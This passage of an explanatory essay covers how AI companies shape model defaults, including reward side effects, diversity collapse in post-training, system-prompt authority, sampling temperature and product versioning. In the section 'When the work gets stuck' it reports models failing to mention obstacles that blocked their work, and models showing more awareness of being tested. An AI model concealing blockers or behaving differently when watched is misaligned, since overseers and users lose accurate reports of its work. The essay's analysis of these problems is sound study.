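A preference can also become everyone's default without majority support. The best-documented case is in OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026). One of ChatGPT's optional personalities, "Nerdy", had a system prompt that instructed the model to be a playful, wise and enthusiastic mentor. OpenAI trained models in this style using a reward signal, and unintentionally gave especially high scores to metaphors about creatures.

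After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI looked into its verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to check for those too. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. Nobody found this very alarming until GPT-5.4, when such mentions became much more common. The Nerdy personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

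OpenAI then compared training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the Nerdy reward tended to score the creature versions higher. This explained the habit in the Nerdy personality, but a third of the mentions came from elsewhere. OpenAI found that over the course of training, mentions without the Nerdy prompt had grown at nearly the same relative rate as mentions with it, though from a much lower starting point. It had applied the reward only to Nerdy responses, but training changes weights that the model uses for every response.

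Training on the model's own outputs then made the habit worse. The reward favoured playful answers, some of which mentioned goblins, so the model mentioned goblins more often. OpenAI used some of the model's outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning, the stage of post-training in which a model learns to imitate example answers. A model trained on these examples became more likely to mention goblins, and its outputs could then become examples too. When OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning examples, it found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

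OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward, and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI had to add an instruction to its coding agent, Codex, to suppress them.

The episode shows that a reward meant for a small group can change everyone's default, but it doesn't show that rewarding playfulness causes hallucination. The change was in style. Mentioning a goblin in a metaphor doesn't mislead readers, and OpenAI did not report that the affected models made more false statements. OpenAI also doesn't describe retraining a model without the reward, which would have been the cleanest test of its explanation.

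Still, the company found this side effect because "goblin" is an unusual word that is easy to count. If a reward for playful answers had made the model slightly more likely to invent a clinical trial, searching for a single word would not have revealed the change. Glazer and colleagues found that some of the same components affect both stories and trivia, which makes that kind of spillover plausible, at least in small models.

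### What happened to GPT-5.2's writing

Customers can also get a worse default because the company was focused on something else. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025 (*Update to GPT-5 System Card*). At a developer meeting the following month, someone asked Sam Altman about complaints that its writing was "unwieldy" and "hard to read" compared with GPT-4.5's. According to Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality*, he replied, "I think we just screwed that up." He said OpenAI had put most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering, and that with "limited bandwidth" the company sometimes neglects one ability while it works on another. He hoped later versions would write much better than GPT-4.5.

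Limited effort and an inherent conflict between the two abilities would both produce a model that codes better and writes worse. If the problem was effort, OpenAI could improve the writing by spending more time and money on it, but if the abilities conflict, better writing would make the model worse at reasoning. Altman attributes the problem to effort and said that even models built for coding should "write well, too". That is also the more convenient explanation for a company that wants customers to wait for the next version.

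Wilkins, in *Sam Altman Says Oops, They Accidentally Made the New Version of ChatGPT*, asks whether skill in one area will start to come at the expense of others. The review he quotes, by the data scientist Mehul Gupta, doesn't suggest that GPT-5.2 gave up invention for accuracy. Gupta's is only one reviewer's impression, but he found the model worse in both respects. He complained that its tone was flatter, and that it contradicted itself on real documents and "hallucinated clarifications that didn't exist". Text can also be hard to read without lacking ideas, and a legal department needs clear prose as much as a novelist does.

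The evidence on whether later models recovered is mixed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which announced the company's September 2026 model, promises clear documents that match the user's writing style and reports that Astra was three times less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to misdescribe its own capabilities. If both claims are right, OpenAI improved its model's writing and one kind of honesty together. But the announcement's tables of results include no test of creative writing. *Astra is worth the fuss. We're still keeping Fable* reports that the model gave its reviewers writing they "wanted to keep", though it often added text that the task didn't need.

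GPT-6.2 Astra came out two months later. In *深度实测 GPT-6.2*, a hands-on review for the Chinese technology site ifanr, Zhang (2026) found it excellent at 3D modelling, games and web design but still weak at writing and communication. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Altman's admission that OpenAI has "more work ahead of us on making the models nice to work with". Mowshowitz reports mostly negative feedback from users, but his main complaint is that the model misjudges what people want it to do, which is a different problem from dull prose.

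OpenAI has therefore not clearly kept Altman's promise, but this is weak evidence of an inherent conflict. The company may have kept prioritizing the abilities it measures and advertises. A better test would be to train two versions of a model on the same reasoning data, add writing data to one, and see whether that version reasons worse.

### Better stories that are more alike

For an advertising agency that wants twenty slogans, variety matters as much as the quality of any one of them. Jiang and colleagues measured how similar models' answers are, using 100 open-ended requests based on real conversations with chatbots. They collected 50 answers to each request from each model and turned every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then compared the embeddings by cosine similarity, on which identical meanings score 1. For 79% of the pairings of a model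 with a request, the model's answers had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were also alike, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote identical mottos for a social media page about success and wealth.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reply that these numbers lack a proper baseline. Jiang and colleagues compared them with pairs of answers to different requests, which score only about 0.1 because they have nothing in common. Schaeffer and colleagues used the same models' answers but compared pairs that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8. In one of Jiang and colleagues' tests, 61% of all pairs answering the same request scored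 above 0.8, two to three times the share among pairs with different ideas. Some convergence remains, but much of the original figure came from answers sharing a topic and a format.

Nobody knows how varied people's answers would be, either. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers mentioned a river. People have compared time to a river since at least Heraclitus, so the models may just be reproducing a human cliché. The researchers tried to collect human answers for comparison but excluded them because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

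Neither study shows how much of the sameness comes from post-training. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured this in Olmo 3, a family of small open models whose developers published versions from every stage of training. They took 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The "Think" version reasons at length before it answers, and the "Instruct" version answers directly. The table gives each stage's effect as a share of the model's variety before post-training.

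| Stage | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating example answers | −62% | −38% |
| Learning from preferred and rejected answers | −4% | −23% |
| Reinforcement learning | +4% | −5% |
| Variety left | 38% | 34% |

Think lost most of its variety by imitating examples that only two other models had written. Instruct started from Think at that point and regained some variety by learning from a wider range of sources. Other versions, which went straight to reinforcement learning without examples or preference ratings, kept 93% of their variety on average. The choice of training data therefore matters a lot, although both fully trained versions ended up at about the same low level.

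In creative writing, Think and Instruct lost about 63% of their variety, but a language model acting as judge preferred their stories to the untrained model's more than 97% of the time. The versions that skipped the first two stages kept nearly all of their variety, but their stories were no better than the untrained model's. A customer who wants one story is better off with the full training, but an agency that wants many different stories might not be, and it wouldn't notice the loss of variety from reading a single sample.

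Wrong answers add variety, so removing mistakes accounts for some of the variety lost. Karouzos and colleagues separated this effect from the narrowing of correct answers by measuring variety among correct answers alone. Narrowing of correct answers made up less than 10% of the decline on one set of programming problems, 57% to 64% on mathematics, and 83% on a test of following detailed instructions. The rest came from removing mistakes. Customers who want accuracy benefit from that part of the decline, but much of the decline doesn't help them.

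On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, taking the most frequent of 16 answers made every model less accurate than relying on a single answer, because the models usually gave the misconception. Variety among answers can also improve accuracy. On school mathematics problems, choosing the most frequent answer raised the untrained model's accuracy by 24 percentage points but Think's by only 0.4. Think was far more accurate to begin with, but its 16 answers were nearly identical, so comparing them added almost nothing.

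### A shared taste for the familiar

In the Borda example, one group outvoted another. Variety can shrink even if all the raters agree. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, blame a general human preference for familiar text. They model a rater's reward for an answer y as

r = r_true + α × log π(y)

where r_true is the answer's real quality, π(y) is its probability under the model before post-training, and α is the strength of the preference for typical text. To estimate α, they took 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had marked as equally correct. The raters still tended to call the more typical answer more helpful, and α came out at 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which model supplied the probabilities.

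Post-training usually rewards good answers while penalising the model for moving too far from its starting point. If β is the strength of that penalty, the best strategy among equally good answers is to give each one a probability proportional to

π(y)^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β

Suppose three equally good jokes start with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. If γ is 4, training changes these to about 87%, 11% and 2%. A slight preference that every rater shares has turned a varied set of jokes into mostly one joke. On a question with a single right answer, differences in real quality can outweigh this effect. The effect is most harmful where many answers are equally good, which is where customers want invention.

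*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* instead blames the standard penalty for making models give too much weight to majority opinions. It proposes splitting the penalty into two parts that a company can adjust separately. Models trained this way were more varied, and more accurate on difficult tasks that allow repeated attempts.

Zhang and colleagues' remedy needs no training. Instead of asking for one joke, the user asks for five, with the probability of each. According to *Verbalized Sampling*, this made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied without reducing factual accuracy. When people rated the variety of jokes on a four-point scale, jokes requested one at a time averaged 1.83 and those from the new method averaged 3.01. But asking for five jokes without probabilities scored 2.93. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) also found little benefit from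 the probabilities. Allowed up to 50 answers, GPT-4o covered 89.8% of the possibilities when asked only to list them all, and 84.3% when also asked for probabilities.

Schaeffer and colleagues got more varied metaphors just by telling models that they were poets who avoid clichés. Among the answers that could be sorted by idea, the share using the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. But the number of distinct ideas did not clearly rise, and the researchers did not check whether the metaphors were good.

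These results conflict with Karouzos and colleagues' conclusion that changes made after training cannot fix the problem on their own. They tested only one such change, stopping the Think models from reasoning before they answered, and it did not bring the variety back. They did not try asking for several answers at once. Post-training seems to make the alternatives less likely without removing them all, so a customer who knows how to ask can get some of them back, while everyone else gets the default answer.

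### Do today's defaults carry over?

A default matters more if later models inherit it, and Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* argues that many will. Companies train new models partly on the outputs of old ones, and Forethought cites experiments in which a model picked up another's attitudes from such text even after researchers had filtered out the obvious examples. Models also learn from what people write about them online. Within a company, many teams must agree to any large change to the written rules for a model's behaviour, and the existing rules have an advantage because billions of conversations have already exposed their faults.

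Customers make change harder too. Forethought points to OpenAI's difficulty in withdrawing GPT-4o, whose manner many users had grown attached to. Developers also write software that depends on a model's behavior. If a law firm's document system relies on the model replying "not found" when a contract lacks a clause, a new model that offers a guess instead could break it. Public expectations are another obstacle, because people are likely to complain when a company visibly drops a standard they approve of.

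Training data can carry defaults from one company's models to another's. Alibaba and DeepSeek made the two models that wrote Think's examples, and some of Instruct's examples came from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The same thing happened within one company with GPT-5.5's goblins, which persisted after the product that rewarded them was gone.

Forethought's essay argues mostly from plausibility and doesn't measure how strong any of these forces are. Forethought also expects companies to be able to change specific, noticeable behaviour easily, and recent releases support that. GPT-5.2's prose differed enough from GPT-4.5's for users to complain, and Google nearly halved its model's wrong answers on one benchmark between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A model's readiness to guess can evidently change within a single release if the company decides to reduce it and can measure the errors. Few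 customers or leaderboards measure how many different stories a model can tell, so a company could carry a narrow range over from one model to the next without anyone noticing.

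## What can a system prompt change, and what can it not?

A developer can adjust a model's default behavior through the system prompt, without waiting for the next release. The attention heads can draw on the prompt at every step, so an instruction such as "offer wild ideas" changes how likely different continuations are without changing the weights. One model can therefore serve an advertising agency and a pharmacy at the same time, and a change to the prompt's wording takes effect with the next message.

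### Who may change what

Companies train their models to give some instructions priority over others. OpenAI publishes its rules in a document called the Model Spec. According to *Our approach to the Model Spec*, every policy and instruction has an authority level, and the model should follow the higher one when two conflict. Nobody can override a small set of hard rules, so a user who asks for help making a bomb should not get it. The rest are defaults. A user who asks to be roasted should generally get the roast, because the policy against abuse has less authority than the request.

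*On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on an earlier version, gives the order of priority as platform, developer, user, guideline and untrusted text. The platform is OpenAI itself, and untrusted text includes web pages that the model reads. If the pharmacy's system prompt restricts the model to certain leaflets and a customer writes "forget the leaflets", the model should follow the pharmacy's instruction.

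The Model Spec's 2025 editions treated the rule against lying as a user-level default that explicit instructions could override, for instance to have the model play a character. Without such instructions, the model should neither state falsehoods nor withhold facts that would change the user's understanding. The first edition, from 2024, ranked possible answers from best to worst as confident and right, hedged and right, no answer, hedged and wrong, and confident and wrong. Unlike most of the benchmarks OpenAI later criticised, this ranking places abstaining above being wrong.

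Anthropic's constitution calls developers "operators". Askell and colleagues want Claude to treat an operator roughly as an employee treats a fairly trusted manager, and to follow reasonable instructions even without an explanation. For example, an airline might forbid its assistant to discuss the weather to avoid seeming to predict delays. Operators can give Claude another name and personality, confine it to certain tasks, or have it withhold some facts, but they can't turn it against users. Whatever the system prompt contains, Claude should tell users what it can't help with, so that they can look elsewhere, and give basic safety information when a life is at risk.

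Lying is not among the constitution's absolute prohibitions, but Askell and colleagues describe the rule against it as close to one, and they rule out even white lies. The rule covers sincere assertions, so brainstorming, arguing one side, persuasive writing and role-play that the user has set up don't count as lying. OpenAI's 2025 text reached a similar result by treating role-play as a permitted exception to a default of honesty. The two approaches would treat a novelist the same way, but they could differ if a developer wanted the model to mislead the developer's own customers, because Anthropic's text leaves much less room for that.

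Neither approach fully covers advertising. A copywriter who asks for a persuasive slogan knows that it isn't a sincere claim, but someone who later reads it at a bus stop didn't see the request and may take it as one. The agency therefore has to check the slogan before publishing it.

### One question, two prompts

Suppose two businesses build on the same model. The advertising agency writes this system prompt:

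> You help copywriters find angles for products. Offer at least eight ideas, and prefer unusual ideas to obvious ones. Put an asterisk after any factual claim that needs evidence before publication.

The pharmacy helpline writes this one:

> You answer questions from a pharmacy's customers. Use only the attached leaflets, and name the one you used. If the leaflets don't contain the answer, reply "Our leaflets don't cover that" and offer a call with the pharmacist.

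Someone then asks each of them, "What is peppermint oil good for?" One of the pharmacy's leaflets recommends peppermint capsules for bloating and warns that they can cause heartburn. None of the leaflets mentions headaches. If the model follows both prompts, the answers should differ like this.

| Part of the answer | Agency | Pharmacy |
|---|---|---|
| Form | A list of eight or more angles | Two or three sentences |
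| Invention | "Winter in a capsule"; a bus shelter that smells of mint | None |
| Bloating | A possible theme, with an asterisk | The recommended use, the heartburn warning and the leaflet's name |
| Headaches | Perhaps another theme, with an asterisk | Left out; if the customer asks, the model offers the pharmacist |

Some of these instructions are more likely to work than others. Asking for eight ideas at once will probably help the agency more than asking for odd ones, since lists restored variety in the earlier experiments and telling GPT-5-mini to be creative did almost nothing. The asterisks depend on the model recognising which of its sentences are factual claims, and it could easily miss "soothes a busy head".

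The pharmacy's prompt restricts the model to the leaflets, so the model will repeat any mistake in them and leave out any good research on peppermint and headaches that they don't include. The pharmacy may accept that because it can review a few dozen leaflets but not everything the model learned in training.

Suppose the agency adds "present every claim as proven", and the pharmacy adds "don't discuss side effects". Under Anthropic's rules, Claude could still write the agency's copy in a confident voice, though it might object to a dangerous health claim. If the copywriter then asked whether peppermint really cures migraines, that would be a sincere question, and Claude should answer it honestly. Claude could also follow the pharmacy's instruction, but it should tell helpline customers that it can't discuss side effects. A customer who reports trouble breathing after taking a capsule should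 still get directions to emergency help.

### Do models follow the prompt?

Models don't always produce these intended results. *IHEval* (2025) used 3,538 examples across nine tasks to test whether models follow the right instruction when a system prompt, a user's message or other text conflict. Every model did much worse when instructions conflicted than when they agreed, and the best open model resolved only 48% of the conflicts correctly. Based on those figures, the customer who writes "forget the leaflets" would have had a fair chance of success.

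Models can miss instructions in a long prompt even when none of them conflict. Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, asked 20 models to write a business report that included a list of required words, each counting as one instruction. With 500 instructions, the best models followed 68%. Few system prompts contain 500 rules, and including a word is simpler than judging whether a leaflet answers a question. Newer models probably do better on both tests. But companies tend to add a rule after every complaint, and OpenAI's *Rethinking skills and prompts for GPT-6 Astra* advises developers to revisit their accumulated instructions to avoid filling the model's context with unnecessary text.

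A model can abstain when the system prompt permits it and still not become more reliable. Suppose customers ask a model 100 questions. It knows the subject of 60 and gets 95% of those right. It guesses on the other 40 and gets 10% right. If it answers all 100, it gets 61 right and 39 wrong.

| How the model uses its permission | Answered | Right | Wrong | Wrong share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
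| Never abstains | 100 | 61 | 39 | 39% |
| Declines the 40 it doesn't know | 60 | 57 | 3 | 5% |
| Declines 40 at random | 60 | 36.6 | 23.4 | 39% |

The last two models abstain equally often, but only one has become more trustworthy. A prompt can change how confident a model must be before it answers, but DeepSeek-V3's wrong birthdays suggest that a prompt can't do much for a model that is equally confident in every answer.

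Real models fall between these extremes. Chen and Wang's careful prompt removed about a fifth of the hallucinations. That makes a paragraph of instructions worth writing, but a pharmacy could not rely on it alone.

An instruction to cite sources works best when the model has sources to cite. In *"According to ..."*, Weller and colleagues (2023) added phrases such as "according to Wikipedia" to questions, and the models' answers shared more wording with Wikipedia. The phrases helped the models use text they had already seen. If a model never learned a fact, any reference it gives for that fact in response to such an instruction will be invented. The pharmacy avoids this problem by attaching the leaflets and allowing "not covered" as an answer.

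### "Be concise"

A harmless-looking instruction can make a model less accurate. In *Phare* (2025), Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues at Giskard, a Paris company that tests AI systems, tested 17 models for hallucination, social bias and harmful content. One experiment compared the same models under neutral system instructions and under instructions to answer concisely.

Giskard's *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers* concludes that simple changes to system instructions dramatically affect hallucination rates. Instructions to be brief made most of the models less reliable. In the worst cases, resistance to hallucination fell by 20%, according to Giskard, as quoted by the technology news site DIGIT.

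A likely reason is that correcting a mistake takes more words than going along with it. Suppose a customer asks the pharmacy why antibiotics clear up colds so quickly. A good answer has to explain that they don't, that viruses cause colds, and that the cold was probably ending anyway. "They kill the germs" is much shorter. A model told to be brief may therefore accept the false premise.

Long answers aren't always safer. Each extra sentence is another chance to be wrong, and a short answer to a sound question may contain no errors. Short answers are riskiest when the question contains a mistake. The pharmacy could write "keep answers short, but first correct any mistake in the question", though it would have to test whether that works on its own model.

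The user's tone matters too. Giskard measured how well models debunked controversial claims when the user sounded unsure, very confident, or somewhere in between. Some models tended to go along with the user, while Anthropic's models and the largest versions of Meta's Llama showed some resistance. Giskard takes this as a sign that companies can address the problem in training. A fix in training would help the pharmacy more than any system prompt, since the pharmacy can't control how its customers phrase their questions.

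In a December 2025 update, Giskard reported that newer models did no better on hallucination resistance than models about a year and a half old. A few months later, Google halved its wrong answers on AA-Omniscience. The results can differ because the two benchmarks measure different things, and a model can learn to decline obscure questions but still accept a false premise.

The effect of an instruction also depends on the model's default, which changes between releases. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*, reports that Astra writes more concisely than its predecessor by default, and that OpenAI suggests revisiting old "be concise" prompts. A developer who added that line because an older model was wordy, and hasn't edited it since, might now get answers that are too short to include a correction. Phare didn't test Astra, so the size of the effect on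 that model is unknown.

### When the work gets stuck

A developer's instructions can make a model more likely to report problems with its work, as OpenAI's own products show. GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its makers intend, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that instructions added in Codex substantially reduce these omissions. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) discusses the problem under the name "Blocker Deception".

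A model can conceal an obstacle without stating anything false. Suppose the pharmacy's leaflets fail to load. The model could report the failure, or it could answer from memory as confidently as usual. Everything it writes about peppermint might be true, but customers would wrongly assume that the pharmacy had approved it. If the model at the agency couldn't open a client's style guide, it might invent the house style, but the copywriter would at least have a chance of noticing.

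Developers who build on GPT-6.2 without the Codex instructions get the models' default behavior. They can write a similar rule, such as "list every file you could not open and every step you skipped". OpenAI's result suggests this would help, but Codex does programming work, and the improvement may not be the same size on a helpline. Developers also have to know about the problem before they can write the rule, and those who switch to the new model because it is cheaper or writes better code may never read a safety report.

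The improvement might be smaller in practice than in tests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, highlights OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra did. He expects such tests to become more misleading over time. If a model reports obstacles more carefully when it suspects a test, the developer's customers would see more omissions than the evaluators did.

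OpenAI used the same kind of fix for the goblins. An instruction is quick to add and easy to remove, so it is attractive when a model is ready for release, but it protects only users of the product that contains it. A developer can also avoid relying on the model's account of its own work by using ordinary software to check whether the leaflets loaded and hold the customer's question until they have.

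### Sampling temperature

Some developers can also change the temperature, T. Each token's probability is then proportional to p^(1/T), where p is its probability at T = 1. Suppose a model is naming a river and, for simplicity, each name is one token.

| Next token | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oder (wrong) | 78% | 60% | 47% |
| Oker (right) | 20% | 30% | 33% |
| Oste (wrong) | 2% | 10% | 19% |

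Changing the temperature never changes how the tokens rank by probability. If the most likely token is wrong, as it is here, a lower temperature makes the right answer rarer, and at a temperature close to zero the model gives the wrong river every time. A developer who lowers the temperature and sees the same answer on every attempt may wrongly conclude that it is correct.

Renze and Guven (2024), in *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, gave nine models multiple-choice questions at temperatures from 0 to 1.6. Between 0 and 1, they found no statistically significant effect on accuracy. This result may not extend to longer text, where small risks add up. If each token has a 0.1% chance of introducing an error, a 400-token answer has a 67% chance of containing none (0.999^400). If a higher temperature raises the risk to 0.5% per token, that chance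 falls to about 13%. A multiple-choice test may miss some of these errors because each answer ends in a single letter.

Temperature affects invention less than many people think. *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?* (Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues, 2024) compared stories that one model generated from one prompt at different temperatures. Higher temperatures were weakly associated with slightly more novelty, and more strongly associated with incoherence. The trivia results from He and colleagues are consistent with these findings.

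The arithmetic also explains why a high temperature doesn't undo the narrowing that post-training causes. In the earlier example of three jokes, training raised each joke's probability to the fourth power. A temperature of 4 would reverse this exactly if it applied to whole jokes, but it applies to each token separately. In the middle of a word or a fixed phrase, where the model is almost certain of the next token, a nonsensical token with a probability of 0.01% would become about a tenth as likely as the expected one. A vocabulary contains many thousands of tokens, so the joke would quickly turn into gibberish. Asking for eight ideas avoids this problem because each idea can still be a fluent sentence.

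Companies had begun to restrict the temperature setting by late 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5 did not accept one when it launched that August. Anthropic accepted values between 0 and 1, but not when Claude used extended thinking, in which it reasons at length before answering. Google kept the setting for Gemini 3 but advised developers to leave it at 1, warning that lower values could make the model repeat itself or reason less well. People who run open-weight models on their own computers can choose any value.

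### What the developer and the user can't see

The pharmacy's customer doesn't see the system prompt. Anthropic's constitution lets Claude decline to reveal its instructions or which model a product is built on, although Claude shouldn't deny being Claude. A business may have good reasons for keeping its prompt private, since it can contain trade secrets. But someone who has learned to trust the helpline's answers might then use the agency's brainstorming tool, recognise the same model's manner, and take a guess that isn't labelled as one as seriously as a quotation from a leaflet. The agency could prevent this with a notice on the screen, which doesn't depend on the model.

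Developers may not know how the wording of their system prompts affects accuracy. LangChain, a company that sells tools for building and testing AI agents, surveyed more than 1,300 people in the field for its *State of Agent Engineering* (2025). About 52% reported testing their agents on prepared sets of examples. The respondents were probably more interested in testing than most developers, and prepared sets can be used to measure tone or speed as well as accuracy. A great many developers therefore probably leave accuracy untested, though the survey doesn't show that most do.

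Informal testing wouldn't reveal much anyway. Suppose a new line in the pharmacy's prompt raises the share of wrong answers from 5% to 7%. A developer who tries 20 questions with each version should expect 1 error before the change and 1.4 after it, and will usually miss the difference. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, the developer would need roughly 2,200 graded answers from each version. At one minute per answer, a pharmacist would need more than 70 hours to grade them all.

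## When do companies sell separate modes or products instead?

A single pharmacy could hardly justify 70 hours of grading for one line of a prompt, but a company that sold the same cautious assistant to 10,000 pharmacies could do the grading once and spread the cost over all of them. Selling separate products also means the company no longer has to find a default that suits both the pharmacy and the advertising agency. Each extra product costs money to build, test and explain, though, and customers have to find the right one.

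### Letting customers sort themselves

Economists call this practice versioning. Shapiro and Varian (1998), in *Versioning*, imagine 100 customers for a piece of information. Forty are impatient and would pay $100 to get it immediately or $40 to get it late. The other sixty are patient and would pay $50 or $30. A seller who offers only the immediate version, at a single price, does best by charging $50, which brings in $5,000. If the seller could tell the two groups apart, it could charge impatient customers $100 and patient ones $50 for the immediate version and earn $7,000.

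A seller usually can't tell which customers are impatient, so it offers both versions and lets people choose. In Shapiro and Varian's example, 40 impatient customers value the immediate version at $100 and the delayed one at $40. If the prices are $100 and $30, they gain nothing by buying the immediate version but $10 by buying the delayed one. The seller therefore has to cut the immediate version to $90. It then earns 40 × $90 + 60 × $30 = $5,400, which is $400 more than it would earn with one version. The example leaves out the cost of providing the delayed version, so adding it is profitable only if that cost is below $400.

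*Versioning Information Goods* (Varian, 1997) describes an IBM printer that was identical to the standard model except for a chip that slowed it from ten pages a minute to five. Every customer prefers the faster printer, and the seller profits from keeping the cheaper one slow. Customers disagree about whether they want invention or accuracy, so a novelist wouldn't prefer a cautious model even if it cost the same as an inventive one.

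Suppose 40 medical firms would pay $100 for a cautious assistant and $40 for a bold one, while 60 agencies would pay $50 for the bold one and $30 for the cautious one. A compromise is worth $70 to the firms and $40 to the agencies. The company can earn at most $4,000 by selling only one of the three. If it sells the cautious assistant for $100 and the bold one for $50, it earns $7,000, and neither group would gain by switching. Differences in taste can therefore be a much better reason to sell separate versions than differences in budget.

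The Copilot data suggested that real customers want both invention and accuracy at different times, unlike my firms and agencies, which each want only one. An agency that wanted both would have to buy both assistants, or a subscription that lets it switch between modes, and then remember to switch.

Computing costs also give an AI company a reason to offer a fast, cheap version, even if all its customers have the same tastes. In *When Is Versioning Optimal for Information Goods?*, Bhargava and Choudhary show that a monopolist should add a lower-quality version if, sold alone, it would win a larger share of the market than the better product would alone. Their rule assumes that quality doesn't affect the cost of serving each customer. That is roughly true of a news report, but a language model uses more computing when it reasons for longer.

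### Bing's three modes

Microsoft once offered almost exactly the switch the agency needs. It added a chatbot to its Bing search engine in February 2023, and in early March it let users choose between Creative, Balanced and Precise modes. Microsoft described Precise answers as shorter and "more search-focused", and Creative ones as longer and more descriptive; Balanced was in between.

That description is mostly about length. Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's advertising and web services, went further and called Precise "much more factual", although he preferred Creative himself (MSPoweruser, *Microsoft*, 2023). Microsoft maintained different models for the modes as well as different instructions. Asked what separated the modes, Parakhin listed "differently fine-tuned and RLHFed models, different prompts" (OnMSFT, 2023). (RLHF is post-training on people's ratings.) By August, Creative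 and Precise ran entirely on OpenAI's GPT-4, while Balanced used a mix of models (The Decoder, *Bing Chat offers 100% GPT-4 in creative and precision modes*).

Users may not have noticed much difference in invention. In Gizmodo's *‘Dance, Bing, Dance’*, a reporter who tried the modes in their first days found that they mainly changed how long the answers were and whether Bing would pretend to have opinions. Precise declined to give an opinion on bears, while Creative called them fascinating and went on to discuss the Chicago Bears football team. But when the reporter asked for an essay on the Gettysburg Address, Creative gave an outline and Precise wrote a short essay. These are only a few prompts, and Microsoft kept adjusting the modes. Microsoft's *Prompts for communicators using the new AI-powered Bing* (2023) mentions that the company's communications staff used the creative setting to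 brainstorm social media posts.

Microsoft also had to maintain each mode separately. After it improved Precise that September, Parakhin joked that a few people had noticed and complained, "Creative has gotten worse - now even Precise is better". Search Engine Roundtable, which quoted him, wrote that Precise usually seemed to get less of Microsoft's attention than the other two modes.

### What Balanced's popularity measured

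In November 2023, Parakhin put Balanced at "maybe 60-70%" of people and the other modes at about 15% each, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Bing Chat / Microsoft Copilot Mode Usage* (2023). It would be easy to conclude that most people want a compromise between invention and accuracy. But Parakhin added that Balanced was "the fastest and the default". Two days later, in a post that CentrumXP (2023) reproduces, he attributed the pattern to people valuing speed more than many realise. (CentrumXP also says that Balanced ran on the older GPT-3.5, which doesn't match Parakhin's August description of a mix that included GPT-4.)

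Being the middle option may also have helped "Balanced", because people who are unsure tend to avoid the extremes. Varian describes an experiment in which Simonson and Tversky offered shoppers two microwave ovens, and 43% chose the more expensive one, at $179.99. When a second group could also choose an oven at $199.99, 60% chose the $179.99 model. "Balanced" is also an inviting name for a middle option.

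The even split between Creative and Precise is more informative, because neither was the default and both ran on GPT-4. Among people who switched from the default, about as many chose Precise as Creative, so the demand for caution extended beyond a few specialists. This comparison is still imperfect, because Search Engine Roundtable's writer associated Creative with image generation, and some people may have chosen it to generate images.

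To separate these explanations, Microsoft would have had to make the modes equally fast and vary the default between users. If about 65% had stayed in whichever mode they started with, the figure would have reflected inertia. Microsoft did withhold the selector from 10% of users for a while as a control group. Comparing the groups could show whether having a choice made people happier, but not which default they would have wanted.

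Microsoft removed the selector in 2024, after renaming the chatbot Copilot. The only explanation on record is secondhand. In *Disaapearance of More Precise and More Creative Options*, a discussion on Microsoft's community site, a user reports that support staff said the aim was to "limit the cognitive overhead of model selection" and let Copilot choose the right model for each conversation. Another user, who relied on Precise for mathematics and physics, suspected that Microsoft removed the selector to sell the paid version. But a paying customer had lost it too, and complained that Copilot now always gave him the creative style.

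The user who relayed the reply also suggested putting the word "creative", "balanced" or "precise" in the prompt as a workaround. That might well recover the length and tone, but it could not bring back a separately trained model unless Copilot happened to select one.

### Speed replaces tone

Microsoft's office assistant has a selector again, but this one doesn't separate requests for invention from requests for groundedness. Collab365 Spaces' *Copilot Chat model picker swaps GPT names* reports that in July 2026 many users of M365 Copilot Chat saw the options Auto, Quick Response and Think Deeper in place of model names. Some workplaces also had Anthropic's Claude Opus, and the named models reappeared for some users a day later. Chris Menard Training's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Model Picker Changed* recommends Quick Response both for summarising, which calls for groundedness, and for generating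 quick ideas, which calls for invention.

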